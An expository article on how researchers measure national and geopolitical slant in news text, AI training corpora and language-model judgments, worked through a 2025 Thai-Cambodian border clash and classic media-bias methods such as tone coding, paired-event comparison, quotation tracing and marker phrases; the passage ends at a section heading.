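# Measuring geopolitical slant in AI training data and its effect on model judgments

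## Geopolitical slant and how a language model is made

Geopolitical slant is a systematic lean for or against particular states, either in a body of text or in the answers of a language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. Models learn to do this from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, where countries are not represented equally. Some governments run large news services in many languages, some censor their press, and some countries get little attention. Researchers try to measure the slant in the text, how much of it reaches the model, and whether it changes the model's answers to questions about a war or a border dispute.

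One border clash illustrates most of the difficulties in measuring geopolitical slant. On the morning of 24 July 2025, Thai and Cambodian soldiers began shooting at each other beside an old Khmer temple. The Thai News Agency (TNA) carried the Thai army's version in *Thai Army*, datelined Surin province, Thailand. In that version, soldiers near "Ta Muen" temple heard a Cambodian drone at about 7:35. Six armed Cambodians then advanced towards the barbed wire in front of a Thai base, the Thais called out warnings, and at about 8:20 the Cambodians opened fire from some 200 metres away. Cambodia's state news agency, Agence Kampuchea Presse (AKP), carried its defence ministry's version in *Cambodian Condemns Thailand 's Agressive Military Operations in Border Tension Areas* (2025). In that version, Thai troops climbed onto "Ta Mone Thom" temple at about 6:30 and laid barbed wire at its base. They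 flew a drone at 7:04, fired upwards by 8:30 and shot at Cambodian troops at 8:46. The ministry said Cambodia responded at 8:47, in self-defence and on its own territory.

Both versions have a drone, barbed wire and a first shot, with the roles reversed. Suppose that a year later someone asks a chatbot who was at fault. It might blame Cambodia, blame Thailand, set out both claims, or decline to answer. The response depends partly on which dispatches were in the model's training text, how many copies of each there were, and what the developer did to the model after training it on that text.

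### From web text to chatbot

A developer builds a chatbot in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the developer assembles a very large collection of text, called the pretraining corpus, and trains the model to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the model would assign slightly more probability to the tokens that actually came next.

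Nobody marks which sentences in the training text are true. Suppose a corpus contains a hundred sentences that begin "The first shots on 24 July came from the", of which eighty continue with "Cambodian side" and twenty with "Thai side". If nothing else in the corpus is relevant, the predictions that score best in training are 80% and 20%. In real corpora, context, wording and the apparent source of a passage also affect the prediction, so it does not simply match the number of copies. Repetition still has some effect, and the truth of a claim affects the prediction only as far as the text reflects it.

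One of the main sources of that text is Common Crawl, a nonprofit organisation that regularly crawls and archives billions of web pages (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026). It releases a new archive roughly every month. The one for November 2026 holds 2.2 billion pages, or about 382 tebibytes of uncompressed content. Developers filter these archives and add other material. OpenAI lists general web content, reference materials, data from partnerships and synthetic data among the sources for GPT-5.5. In its official summary of the training content, OpenAI reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, the top bracket on the form. No team of people could read a corpus of that size, so any statement about its slant has to rely on samples, searches or automatic classification.

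Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given the question "Who started the fighting at the temple?", a base model may continue with an answer or with more questions, as on a forum page. The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant, or chat model. The developer trains it further on example answers and on preference ratings, in which people or other models compare two answers and mark the better one. Anthropic says that pretraining gave Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, its language capabilities, and that "substantial post-training" then aimed to make it an effective assistant whose behaviour fits the values in the company's published constitution.

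Post-training uses far less text than pretraining, but it directly shapes how the model answers questions. Raters may prefer answers that blame a rival state, a written guideline may steer the model away from territorial disputes, and the example answers may come from people who all read the same newspapers. So a chat model's slant is not, by itself, evidence about its pretraining corpus.

### Three senses of slant

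"Slant" can mean which countries and events a text covers, how favourably it treats them, or whose account of the facts it uses. These often occur together, but not always, and a method that detects one can miss the others.

Coverage is the easiest to overlook, because the evidence is text that isn't there. TNA's dispatch mentioned two landmine attacks that had seriously injured Thai soldiers in the preceding weeks, and AKP's listed two bombs that Thai jets had dropped on a road. Neither agency mentioned the other's item, though TNA may have filed before the bombs fell. Governments can produce the same effect deliberately and nationwide. Waight, Yang and colleagues point out in *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that when a country prohibits its local media from criticising the government, the training data in that country's language may become less critical too.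 Even if every article in such a corpus were accurate, the corpus would still be slanted because it lacks the articles that nobody was free to write.

Favourability concerns tone and evaluation. For example, AKP passed on the Cambodian ministry's phrase "brutal and unlawful military aggression", while TNA wrote that Thai troops "responded with restraint". A human coder or a classifier can identify such language fairly easily. Favourability is also independent of the volume of coverage, since a powerful state may dominate the news and be portrayed negatively in most of it.

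Slant in the third sense can remain even in a sentence without adjectives. "Thai troops opened fire at 8:46 at Ta Mone Thom temple, Oddar Meanchey province" might well score near zero on a measure of tone, yet it accepts Cambodia's position on who shot first, what the temple is called and whose land it stands on. An outside account of the fighting, *At Least a Dozen Killed as Fighting Erupts Along Cambodia-Thailand Border*, places the temple in one of four areas where the two states have yet to demarcate the border. Even a careful third party has trouble avoiding this kind of slant. Malaysia's news agency, Bernama (2025), reported both sides' claims in one article, but it gave the Thai army's first, along with the Thai name for the temple and a location in Thailand's Surin province.

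The distinction applies to models' answers as well as to news text. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026), a test of how evenly models discuss international conflicts, scores framing separately from attribution of responsibility. Framing differs when a model writes "collateral damage" for one country and "civilian casualties" for another, while attribution differs when it writes that one country's forces "committed" violations but that violations "occurred" in the other's case.

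### Measured from what?

Researchers measure slant against a reference point, which is the standard they choose to treat as unslanted. For example, Thailand has about four times as many people as Cambodia. If a corpus held three documents about Thailand for every one about Cambodia, it would lean towards Thailand by the standard of equal coverage per country, but slightly towards Cambodia by the standard of equal coverage per inhabitant. Counting documents more carefully would not settle which standard is right, so a figure for slant means little without its reference point.

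Researchers mostly use one of two reference points to assess a model's judgments about what states do. The first is equal treatment, which means the model should judge two countries the same way if they do the same thing. Abboud and colleagues test this by swapping country names. In one of their scenarios, set in 2028, Russian forces drop a 2,000-pound bomb on an apartment building in a place called Eastville to kill one suspected militant, and 106 Ukrainian civilians die. A second version swaps the two nationalities and keeps every other detail the same. An even-handed model should rate both attacks as equally severe. The second reference point is a country's actual conduct. Choi, Choi and Jang (2026) defend this choice in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, for a benchmark built on UN Security Council records. On this view, a model should describe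 each state as it has behaved, and the description is biased only where it departs from the record.

Judging a model by conduct and judging it by equal treatment can lead to opposite conclusions about the same answers. For example, a prompt might state that in February 2022 Russia sent its army across the border towards Ukraine's capital, and ask for a legal assessment, which the model provides. When the names are swapped, so that Ukraine's army marches on Moscow, the model objects that this never happened. The answers are unbiased by the standard of conduct, because the model has the history right, but biased by the standard of equal treatment, because Russia got a legal analysis of its invasion while Ukraine got a defence of its record. Abboud and colleagues call this pattern the "accuracy channel". They grant that the correction may be accurate from the model's perspective, but still count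 it as unequal treatment because users who ask about the two versions receive different analyses. Conversely, a model that divided the blame for the 2022 invasion equally in both versions would pass the test of equal treatment and fail the test of conduct.

A standard of equal treatment requires no judgment about history, so it suits invented scenarios, but it can penalise a model for answers that reflect real facts. A standard based on conduct rewards such answers, but somebody has to compile the record and decide what belongs in it, and that person may also have a slant. This standard works best where the record is undisputed, as with votes in a public body.

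The clash at the temple has no such record. More than a year later, in AKP's *Defence Ministry Rejects Thailand's Claim That Cambodia Fired First*, dated 1 September 2026, the ministry was still insisting that Thailand had attacked first. Regional observers have not resolved the matter either. Beltran (2026), in *Asean monitors*, reported for the *South China Morning Post* that a 13-member team from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations toured the Thai side in June 2026, where officials briefed it on Cambodian landmines and rockets. On the Cambodian side, the team saw damage to a temple that Phnom Penh blamed on Thai forces. The fighting of 2025 had by then killed more than 100 people. So nobody can yet check the answer "Cambodia fired first" against what the two sides did. Without knowing who fired first, a researcher could still test whether the model leans toward one country by writing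 a neutral account of a border skirmish, running it with the two names in each order, and seeing whether the blame follows the name.

### Log-odds

Many tests of this kind use a forced-choice probe, which makes the model pick one of two countries and reads off the probability it gives to each. Researchers often express the result in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. Say a prompt describes a skirmish between Thailand and Cambodia and asks which country acted more justifiably. The model gives "Thailand" a probability of 0.60 and "Cambodia" 0.15, and the remaining 0.25 goes to other words. Then

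log-odds = ln(0.60 / 0.15) = ln 4 ≈ +1.39

in Thailand's favour. With the two probabilities exchanged, the result would be −1.39, so leans of equal strength in opposite directions get the same number with opposite signs. Adding 1 to the log-odds always multiplies the odds by about 2.7, wherever on the scale one starts, and this makes it easy to compare a model before and after some step of training by subtraction. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, who use this scale to compare base models with chat models, translate +1 as odds of roughly 2.7 to 1 and +3 as roughly 20 to 1.

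The log-odds don't show how much probability the model gave to the two permitted answers combined. Probabilities of 0.004 and 0.001 also give +1.39, even though the model has then put 99.5% of its probability on something else. Bladon and Bent therefore also track the combined probability of the two answers. The scale also uses equal treatment as its reference point, since a log-odds of 0 means no preference between the names. If the prompt describes a real event in which one state was the aggressor, a model that matched the record would score well away from 0.

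### From text to advice

This research addresses the worry that training a model on slanted text leads it to give slanted advice. The claim involves five steps, each of which needs its own evidence: news text enters a corpus, the corpus is used to train a base model, post-training turns the base model into a chat model, the chat model makes judgments about countries, and those judgments affect the advice it gives in a crisis.

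Not all published text ends up in a training corpus. A crawler may miss a site, a filter may discard its pages, and a developer who removes duplicates may reduce a hundred copies of a dispatch to one. Publishers can also ask to be excluded, and Common Crawl keeps a public list of the legal opt-out requests it has received. If commercial newspapers withdrew and free-to-read state news agencies stayed, a corpus could be more slanted than the press it was collected from.

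Presence in the corpus does not guarantee an effect on the base model, since a few documents among billions may leave no detectable trace. The cleanest test is to train otherwise identical models with and without the text in question. For models that already exist, an outsider would at least need to know what the corpus contained, and often cannot find out. Many companies release a model's weights for anyone to download, but *From Tokens To Agents* warns that open weights do not mean open data. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) audits 41 model entries from 17 families against 24 indicators of what developers disclose about pretraining. Fully open projects are rarer and much more useful here. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), for instance, describes a release that includes the data mixtures and a saved copy of the model from every major training stage, including three stages within post-training,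 so an outsider can look for the stage at which a preference appears.

Post-training may strengthen a model's slant, reverse it, or hide it behind polite refusals. The only way to tell which happened is to ask the base model and the chat model the same questions. Even then, a neutral score for a base model is ambiguous, since Bladon and Bent concede that a base model may have a bias that their multiple-choice format does not reveal.

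The last two links concern how the model is used. A chat model that favors one country's name in a forced choice may not do so when a user supplies evidence and asks an open question, so a test should resemble the judgments people will request. A model's advice also may not follow from its judgment. It may blame Cambodia for the first shot and still recommend a ceasefire, or blame nobody and recommend air strikes. To show that slant affects the advice, a researcher has to hold the crisis fixed, change only the countries, and find that the recommended action changes too.

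A correlation between slant in the training data and slant in a model's judgments also does not show that the first caused the second. Suppose a corpus is hostile to a state, and a model trained on it recommends a hard line against that state. The hostile text may have caused the recommendation. Alternatively, the state may have invaded its neighbour, and both the news coverage in the corpus and the model's post-training may reflect the invasion.

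## How researchers measure national bias in news coverage

A newspaper that prints mostly bad news about a country may be slanted against it, or the country may have had a bad year. Journalism scholars were trying to separate these explanations decades before anyone trained a language model, and their methods can be applied to training corpora. Five are especially useful: comparing coverage with a record of events, scoring the tone of the text, comparing the reporting of two similar events, tracing whose words an outlet repeats, and counting the phrases that one side of a dispute prefers. These methods measure different kinds of slant, and each has at least one known weakness.

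### Which events become news

Much of the work on selection, meaning which countries and events get into the news at all, starts from Galtung and Ruge's *The Structure of Foreign News* (1965), which lists twelve factors that make an event more likely to become news. For example, a murder suits a daily paper because the whole event fits between two issues, while the building of a dam goes unnoticed until its inauguration. Galtung and Ruge expected eight of the factors to hold in any culture. The other four, which they thought important "at least in the north-western corner of the world", favour events that involve elite nations, elite people, named individuals or bad consequences. An event that is weak on one factor can make up for it on another. News from a culturally distant country should therefore focus more on its leaders, since readers identify less with its ordinary people.

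Galtung and Ruge tested some of this on 1,262 cuttings from four Norwegian newspapers, covering crises in the Congo and Cuba in 1960 and in Cyprus in 1964. Top Congolese leaders appeared in 47% of the news items on the Congo, and top Belgian leaders in 15%. For Cuba and the United States, the figures were 53% and 23%. Galtung and Ruge expected the pattern to weaken or reverse for ordinary people. It did in the Congo coverage, but in the Cuba coverage ordinary Cubans appeared in 24% of items and ordinary Americans in only 6%.

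The cuttings also show that several newspapers may rely on the same few sources. Four foreign news agencies (Associated Press, United Press International, Reuters and Agence France-Presse) supplied about 87% of what the Norwegian papers printed on the three crises. A researcher who counted four newspapers as four separate views of the Congo would therefore mostly be counting the same agencies more than once.

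The study is weak because it has no record of the events themselves. Congolese leaders may have filled the news because Norwegian editors found ordinary Congolese hard to identify with, or because those leaders were doing most of what mattered in July 1960. Galtung and Ruge admitted that they had no baseline for "what really happened". In *International News*, Rosengren (1974) extended this criticism to attempts to test their theory, most of which neglected data from outside the media.

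Baum and Zhukov (2015), in *Filtering revolution*, compared newspaper coverage of the 2011 Libyan civil war with a separate record of events. They collected 213,406 articles containing the word "Libya" from 2,252 newspapers in 113 countries. For the record, they listed 1,510 events in Libya, with the date, place, participants and casualties of each. They then calculated what share of a country's newspapers ran a Libya story in the days after a given type of event.

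| Days following | Newspapers in democracies | Newspapers in non-democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent protests | 22% | 8% |
| Government killings of civilians | 22% | 11% |
| Rebel killings of civilians | 16% | 18% |

The difference in the last row could be due to chance, but a finer analysis, by newspaper and day, found a large difference. If rebels had killed or wounded 18 civilians the day before, rather than none, the average newspaper in a non-democracy was 131% more likely to run a story on Libya, while the average newspaper in a democracy was about 1% more likely. Three protests the day before, rather than none, made a story 45% less likely in non-democracies and made no clear difference in democracies.

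Baum and Zhukov treat both the autocratic and the democratic press as slanted. They argue that autocrats fear a successful revolt abroad will inspire one at home, so newspapers under their influence play down protest and play up the crimes of rebels. Commercial newspapers, in their view, prefer novelty and drama, which favours whoever is challenging the existing order. They also considered whether democratic papers were simply supporting NATO's intervention. After the intervention began, newspapers in NATO members and in other democracies responded to most types of event in much the same way, which counts against that explanation.

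Their event record is not fully independent, however. They compiled it from newswires and broadcasters, including Reuters, the BBC, Al Jazeera, Russia's RIA Novosti and China's Xinhua, and kept these sources separate from the newspapers under study. The mix of regions should offset the omissions of any one source. But if every source missed a killing in a remote town, the record would omit it, and the study could not detect that the newspapers had missed it too. The measure is also coarse. A newspaper counts as having covered Libya after a massacre even if its article the next day was about evacuating its home country's citizens.

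Pooling news from many countries into one collection also gives more weight to the countries that publish more. Democracies made up 52% of the countries in the study but published 86% of the articles, partly because the average democracy had 18 or 19 daily newspapers and the average non-democracy had 7 or 8. A collection of all the articles would therefore have mostly reflected the democratic press's choices about what to cover, even with every country represented.

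### Tone

The oldest way to measure tone is to have people read the text. Researchers draw a sample, write rules for what counts as favourable, neutral or hostile, and have at least two people label the same items without consulting each other. The result is the share of each label for a given country or outlet. The labels are of little use unless the readers, known as coders, mostly agree, and the raw percentage of agreement can mislead because coders sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

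κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which two coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two coders read 100 sentences about Cambodia, and each labels 90 neutral and 10 hostile. They agree on 84 of the neutral sentences and 4 of the hostile ones, so their raw agreement is 0.88. By chance they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 of the sentences, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33. Raw agreement is high because both coders label most sentences neutral, but they agree on fewer than half of the sentences each labels hostile. If each coder had split the labels evenly, the same 88% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.76.

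Kappa measures agreement between coders, so it cannot reveal a slant they share. Two coders who grew up reading the same newspapers may agree almost perfectly while both mistaking a sneer at a rival state for a statement of fact. Recruiting coders from the countries concerned helps, but kappa will then probably fall, and the researcher has to decide whether the disagreement reflects error or a real difference in how people read the text.

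Human coding is also slow, so several projects count words instead. GDELT, a database that monitors news around the world, gives each article a tone score equal to the percentage of its words on a list of positive words minus the percentage on a list of negative words. An article of 400 words with 12 positive and 32 negative words scores 3 − 8 = −5. The calculation takes almost no time, and anyone can repeat it.

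But the score is for the whole article, so it doesn't measure the article's attitude to a particular country. A sympathetic report on an earthquake in Turkey scores as negative because it is full of words like "dead" and "destroyed". The Thai and Cambodian state agencies' dispatches about the first morning of the border clash blame opposite sides, but both would probably score as negative because both describe an attack.

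The remedy is to record tone towards a named country. Schlessinger, Bennet and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the obscured influence of state-controlled media*, did this by hand for quotations in European and Russian news. A team of nine analysts labelled each quotation with its speaker, its topic and its sentiment towards an entity, such as "negative to U.S." The paper's main text reports no kappa or similar measure of agreement between the analysts, so readers cannot tell how much the labels depend on who assigned them. The labels also cover more than attitude, because a quotation counted as negative if it either criticised the entity or contained information unfavourable to the entity's goals, status or conditions. An accurate statement that a country's economy had shrunk would therefore count as negative towards that country.

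In *Framing the world*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) automatically measured the tone towards countries in 70 years of *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's main newspaper. They trained a separate word-embedding model on each year's text. Each model represents every word as a list of 300 numbers, which training adjusts so that words from similar contexts end up with similar numbers. They then compared each country's name with friendly words, such as "friend" and "ally", and hostile ones, such as "enemy" and "foe". The closer a country's name was to the friendly words relative to the hostile ones, the more favourable its score. They rotated the yearly models into a common frame so that scores would be comparable across years. The method produced 6,419 yearly scores for 94 countries, and the trends closely followed the major turning points in Chinese foreign policy.

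That match is some evidence that the scores capture the newspaper's attitude. But the method relies on which words appear in similar contexts and doesn't account for who does what to whom. The sentence "our Korean comrades crushed the enemy" praises the Koreans but also puts them next to "enemy". The scores also depend on the choice of axis. Chen and colleagues justify using friend versus enemy partly by pointing out that the opposition is fundamental in Mao's writings. It suits a party newspaper better than a financial daily, which might criticize a country by calling it a credit risk. Researchers can instead train a classifier on human labels, an approach they also apply to web corpora.

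### The same act by different states

Even a good measure of tone can't establish bias by itself, because hostile coverage may be a fair response to what a state did. The political scientist Robert Entman addressed this problem in *Framing U.S. Coverage of International News* (1991) by comparing coverage of two similar acts by opposing states. On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, killing 269 people. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655, killing 290. In both cases the military had apparently mistaken a civilian airliner for a hostile aircraft.

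Entman compared how major American news organisations covered the two events. In this method, the researcher collects coverage of both from the same outlets over similar periods, then checks whether each text names a person or state as the agent, invites readers to identify with the victims, calls the event an attack or a tragedy, and treats it as typical of the nation responsible. The differences between the two resulting profiles are the evidence of slant.

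Coverage of the two flights differed sharply. The Nation's *How the US Media Demonizes Iran* quotes Entman as saying that coverage of the Korean flight stressed "the moral bankruptcy and guilt of the perpetrating nation", while coverage of the Iranian flight dwelt on the difficulties of operating complex military technology. *Newsweek*'s cover was "Murder in the Air" for the Korean flight and "Why It Happened" for the Iranian one. The Nation also quotes a *New York Times* editorial that called the shootdown of the Iranian flight "nonetheless an accident", asked readers to put themselves in the captain's place, and said Iran might bear some responsibility for not keeping civilian planes away from the fighting. American outlets also gave the Iranian flight much less coverage, so the comparison captured differences in selection as well as framing.

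Comparing coverage of the two shootdowns is like swapping the country names in a test of a language model, as Abboud and colleagues do, except that the shootdowns differed in more than the countries involved. The Korean airliner had strayed far into Soviet airspace, while the Iranian one was on a scheduled route. A Soviet pilot had the Korean plane in sight, but the crew of the *Vincennes* were relying on radar during a skirmish with Iranian boats. The Soviet government at first denied responsibility, while the US government admitted it the same day. Some of these differences make the American action look more like an accident, so even a press with no national loyalties might have covered the two events somewhat differently. A researcher can list the differences and argue about each, but can't estimate from only two events how much each one affected the coverage.

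Researchers can also reverse the design and compare how the press of two countries covers a single event. *MH17 Incident*, a thesis on the Malaysian airliner that a missile destroyed over eastern Ukraine in 2014, draws on Entman's contrast between a "murder" frame and a "technical glitch" frame and compares the *New York Times* with a Russian newspaper. The facts of the event are then identical for both papers. But if the papers frame the event in opposite ways, the comparison shows only that at least one is slanted, not which one.

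### Whose words an outlet repeats

A reporter can write every sentence in a neutral tone and still favour one government by quoting mainly its officials. The simplest way to measure this is to list the quotations on a topic, identify each speaker's country, and report each country's share. On the morning of the Thai-Cambodian clash, each state agency relied on its own country's military or defence ministry, so this method would have shown either dispatch to be almost entirely one-sided. The count is easy to do, but it gives equal weight to a quotation the reporter endorses and one the reporter goes on to refute.

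It also does not show how the quotation reached the outlet. Schlessinger and colleagues traced this using 618,328 quotations from 123,396 articles that 454 outlets published between May 2018 and October 2019. A language model grouped quotations that were the same apart from small changes of wording or translation. It found 94% of the true matches, but only 78% of the matches it proposed were correct. The researchers then identified 16,870 instances in which one outlet used a quotation after another outlet had used it.

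Not every instance is equally good evidence of influence. If dozens of outlets carry a statement by the American president, the fact that one printed it an hour after another means little. So Schlessinger and colleagues weighted each shared quotation. For the possible influence of outlet A on outlet B, a quotation contributes

(1 / √N) × √M × F

where N is the number of outlets that used the quotation, M is how many times B used it, and F is the fraction of B's uses that came after A first published it. Suppose four outlets used a quotation, B used it four times, and three of those uses came after A's. The contribution is 1/2 × 2 × 3/4 = 0.75. In the data, 57 outlets used one American statement about Turkey's purchase of Russian air defence systems. With 57 outlets in place of four, the same pattern would contribute only about 0.20.

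The last step was to estimate what B would have printed without A. Schlessinger and colleagues fitted a statistical model of how quotations spread through the network, adjusting for similarities between outlets, such as belonging to the same geopolitical community. They calculated A's effect by subtracting how often the model predicted B would have used the same quotations without A from how often B actually used them after A. On average, the effect of Russian state-controlled media on other Russian outlets was 24.2%, meaning that roughly a quarter of the times these outlets used a quotation after state media, they would not have used it if state media had not done so first. The figure for Echo of Moscow, a radio station known for its independence, was 24.7%. Eight countries outside Russia had both state-affiliated and independent outlets in the data, and in all eight Russian state media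 had more effect on the state-affiliated ones.

These percentages depend on how well the model accounts for other reasons outlets might print the same words. If a news agency and a daily newspaper both had reporters at the same press conference, the newspaper would still appear to follow the agency, because the agency publishes within minutes and the newspaper the next morning. The discount for widely used quotations reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the fastest agency will repeatedly publish first. The figures should be read as estimates of dependence, which would be too high wherever the model has missed a shared source.

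A stranger result was that the Russian-language service of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, came out as slightly pro-American. This was because it often quoted American officials criticising Russia, and the analysts had correctly labelled those quotations as negative to Russia. But the articles went on to rebut the quotations. When RT quoted the US Secretary of State, Mike Pompeo, accusing Russia of violating a treaty on nuclear missiles, it followed with a comment or a Kremlin statement that the United States was the violator. Readers would have come away with the opposite of what the label recorded. Schlessinger and colleagues found this by looking at the articles behind a number that surprised them, and a similar reversal behind an unsurprising number could easily go unnoticed. Matching longer passages, a technique known as text reuse, keeps more of the surrounding words.

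### Marker phrases

Slant can show in the choice between two names for the same thing. In 2005, Republicans in the US Congress said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant?*, used such differences to place 433 American daily newspapers on a political scale. Their method needs reference speakers whose positions the researcher already knows, in this case members of Congress.

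They began with all two-word and three-word phrases in the 2005 Congressional Record, the transcript of proceedings in Congress. They dropped phrases that newspapers almost never use, such as "yield the remainder of my time", and those too common to be informative, such as "third quarter". For each remaining phrase they calculated a chi-squared statistic, which is large when the two parties use the phrase at different rates and use it often enough that the difference is unlikely to be chance. They used this instead of a simple ratio of Republican to Democratic uses, which would have favoured phrases that one Republican happened to say once. They kept the 500 highest-scoring phrases of each length.

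Next, they measured how the use of each phrase changes with the speaker's position. They took the position of a member of Congress to be George W. Bush's share of the vote in the member's district or state in 2004. For each phrase they fitted a straight line to the relative frequency with which members used it, which gave an intercept *a* (the expected frequency at position zero) and a slope *b* (how much the frequency rises as the position moves up the scale). A newspaper has no district, so the calculation then runs in reverse. Given the newspaper's frequency *f* for every phrase, its estimated position is

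position = Σ b(f − a) / Σ b²

with both sums taken over all the phrases. This is the position at which the lines for all the phrases, taken together, come closest to the newspaper's actual usage. Phrases with steep slopes count for more, and a phrase with a slope of zero has no effect.

The border dispute gives a small example. Let the Thai foreign ministry stand at +1 and the Cambodian one at −1, and take two phrases, "Ta Muen" (the Thai name of the temple) and "Ta Mone Thom" (the Cambodian name). Suppose the Thai ministry uses "Ta Muen" 90% of the time and the Cambodian ministry 10% of the time. The line for "Ta Muen" then has a = 0.5 and b = +0.4, and the line for "Ta Mone Thom" has a = 0.5 and b = −0.4. A newspaper that uses the Thai name in 60% of cases and the Cambodian name in 40% has the position

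[0.4 × (0.6 − 0.5) + (−0.4) × (0.4 − 0.5)] / [0.4² + (−0.4)²] = 0.08 / 0.32 = 0.25

or a quarter of the way from the midpoint to the Thai ministry. The newspaper need not have printed one hostile word to get this score. Of the five measures, marker phrases come closest to detecting whose account of the facts a text has adopted.

The scores are noisy on real data. When Gentzkow and Shapiro applied the formula to members of Congress, the estimates had a correlation of only 0.61 with the members' known positions. Squaring that gives 37%, so about 63% of the variation in newspapers' measured slant is noise if the formula is as noisy for newspapers as it is for politicians. The newspapers' scores also had a correlation of 0.40 with readers' ratings of them on a media website. Researchers can use scores this noisy to find patterns across hundreds of newspapers, but they can't conclude much about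 any one newspaper.

Some of the phrases also mark a topic more than a viewpoint. "Rosa Parks" and "Arctic refuge" were among the most Democratic phrases, and "Supreme Court of Texas" and "Grand Ole Opry" were among the most Republican. The *Chicago Defender*, which has served Black readers since 1905, scored more than 13 standard deviations from the average because it often printed "African American", a phrase that Democrats in Congress used much more than Republicans. A newspaper about Black communities will use that phrase whatever its politics. Gentzkow and Shapiro left the *Defender* out of their analysis.

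They also left out Associated Press stories, because some newspapers don't archive the agency copy they reprint. That is reasonable for American domestic politics, but leaving out agency stories in foreign news could remove most of the text, given how much of their coverage the Norwegian papers took from agencies.

More basically, the method requires a set of speakers who disagree in public. China has no equivalent of the two parties in Congress, and the state owns all its general-interest newspapers. Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2018), in *Media Bias in China*, therefore measured the political control of 117 newspapers from the kinds of content they printed between 1999 and 2010. Of the nine types of content they classified, two were signs of a government mouthpiece: mentions of political leaders and citations of the party's official news agency. Four were sensitive or negative subjects: corruption,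 disasters, accidents, and controversies that overseas opposition media covered heavily. The last three, crime, sport and entertainment, were commercial. They combined the nine using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum along which the newspapers differ most.

The index doesn't compare newspapers with a reference speaker, so Qin and colleagues had to show afterwards that it measured government control. Official party papers scored much higher than commercial ones. Among newspapers in the same market and year, one that scored a standard deviation higher had 33% less advertising revenue, as one would expect if propaganda puts readers off. Provinces with higher scores also had more internet censorship.

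Principal component analysis finds the largest difference between newspapers, but the researcher must interpret what that difference represents. Here the difference was mainly between mouthpiece and commercial content, since party and commercial papers hardly differed in how much they covered corruption, accidents and disasters. Newspapers can also carry government-written text on subjects that the index counts as commercial. *Speaking with One Voice*, a brief from Stanford's SCCEI, a centre for research on China's economy, summarises a study of articles that the Chinese government scripted for newspapers to print. About 20% of the scripted material concerned crime and crises. A scripted crime story could therefore make a newspaper look less controlled. The index also measures only how closely a newspaper follows its owner, so a researcher would need another measure to find out whether the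 owner favours or opposes a particular foreign state.

### Governments as reference speakers

To measure slant between countries with marker phrases, a researcher has to draw the phrases from people who speak for states rather than from members of Congress. The two obvious sources are speeches at the United Nations and statements by foreign ministries.

Every UN member state may give one speech at the General Debate each September, and all the speeches are available in English. This gives small states the same standing as large ones and keeps the type of text constant. But one speech a year contains few words about any single dispute, and diplomats use similar language, so the differences between states may be faint. Researchers also need a number for each state's position. They could derive it from the state's votes in the General Assembly, but the resulting scale would reflect whatever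 divides the Assembly most, which may have little to do with a particular dispute, such as one over a temple on the Thai border.

Foreign ministry statements deal with the dispute itself, and ministries can issue them as often as they like, so they offer many more usable phrases. Ministries also write them to persuade. Some ministries publish far more in English than others, and a translator's habits can look like a government's preferred terms. If there are only two governments, the researcher can simply assign them +1 and −1, as in the temple example.

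Zero on the scale is a midpoint between official vocabularies, so a score of zero doesn't mean that coverage is accurate. Russian officials long called the invasion of Ukraine a "special military operation". On a scale from Moscow's wording to Kyiv's, an outlet that alternated between that phrase and "invasion" would score close to neutral, while one that always wrote "invasion" would appear to lean towards Ukraine.

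A newspaper's score can also change because a government changes its own language. Suppose the Thai ministry in the example became more conciliatory and used "Ta Muen" only 70% of the time, while the Cambodian ministry stayed as it was. The line for "Ta Muen" would then have a = 0.4 and b = +0.3, and the line for "Ta Mone Thom" a = 0.6 and b = −0.3. The newspaper, which still uses "Ta Muen" 60% of the time and "Ta Mone Thom" 40%, would now score 0.12 / 0.18, or about 0.67, up from 0.25. Its score would rise only because the ministry's language had moved closer to its own, but a researcher who tracked the newspaper over those years might report a growing Thai slant. Fixing the phrases and slopes from a single period would avoid this, but it would miss new vocabulary.

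Using governments as reference speakers also treats each government's language as its whole country's. The language of an exiled Russian newspaper that calls the invasion of Ukraine a war would score as Ukrainian, and an opposition party's phrases would not be on the scale.

The problem of the *Chicago Defender* also arises here, and it is harder to fix. Thai officials mention Surin province more often than Cambodian officials do, so a local paper in Surin would score as pro-Thai for reporting on its own roads and schools. Deleting all place names from the list of phrases would remove "Surin", but also "Ta Muen" and "Ta Mone Thom", which are among the clearest signs of whose claim to the temple a text accepts.

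## Scoring a training corpus by sampling and classifying documents

A training corpus usually has no list of outlets like the ones the newspaper studies all began with. It mixes news with shop pages, forums, blogs and encyclopedias, and it may not record where a document came from. Dates are also unreliable, because a crawl records when the crawler visited a page, which may be years after somebody wrote it. Researchers therefore have to work mainly from the text to find out whether a corpus leans for or against a country. One common method is to draw a random sample of documents and have language models label them.

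### How a web crawl differs from a newspaper archive

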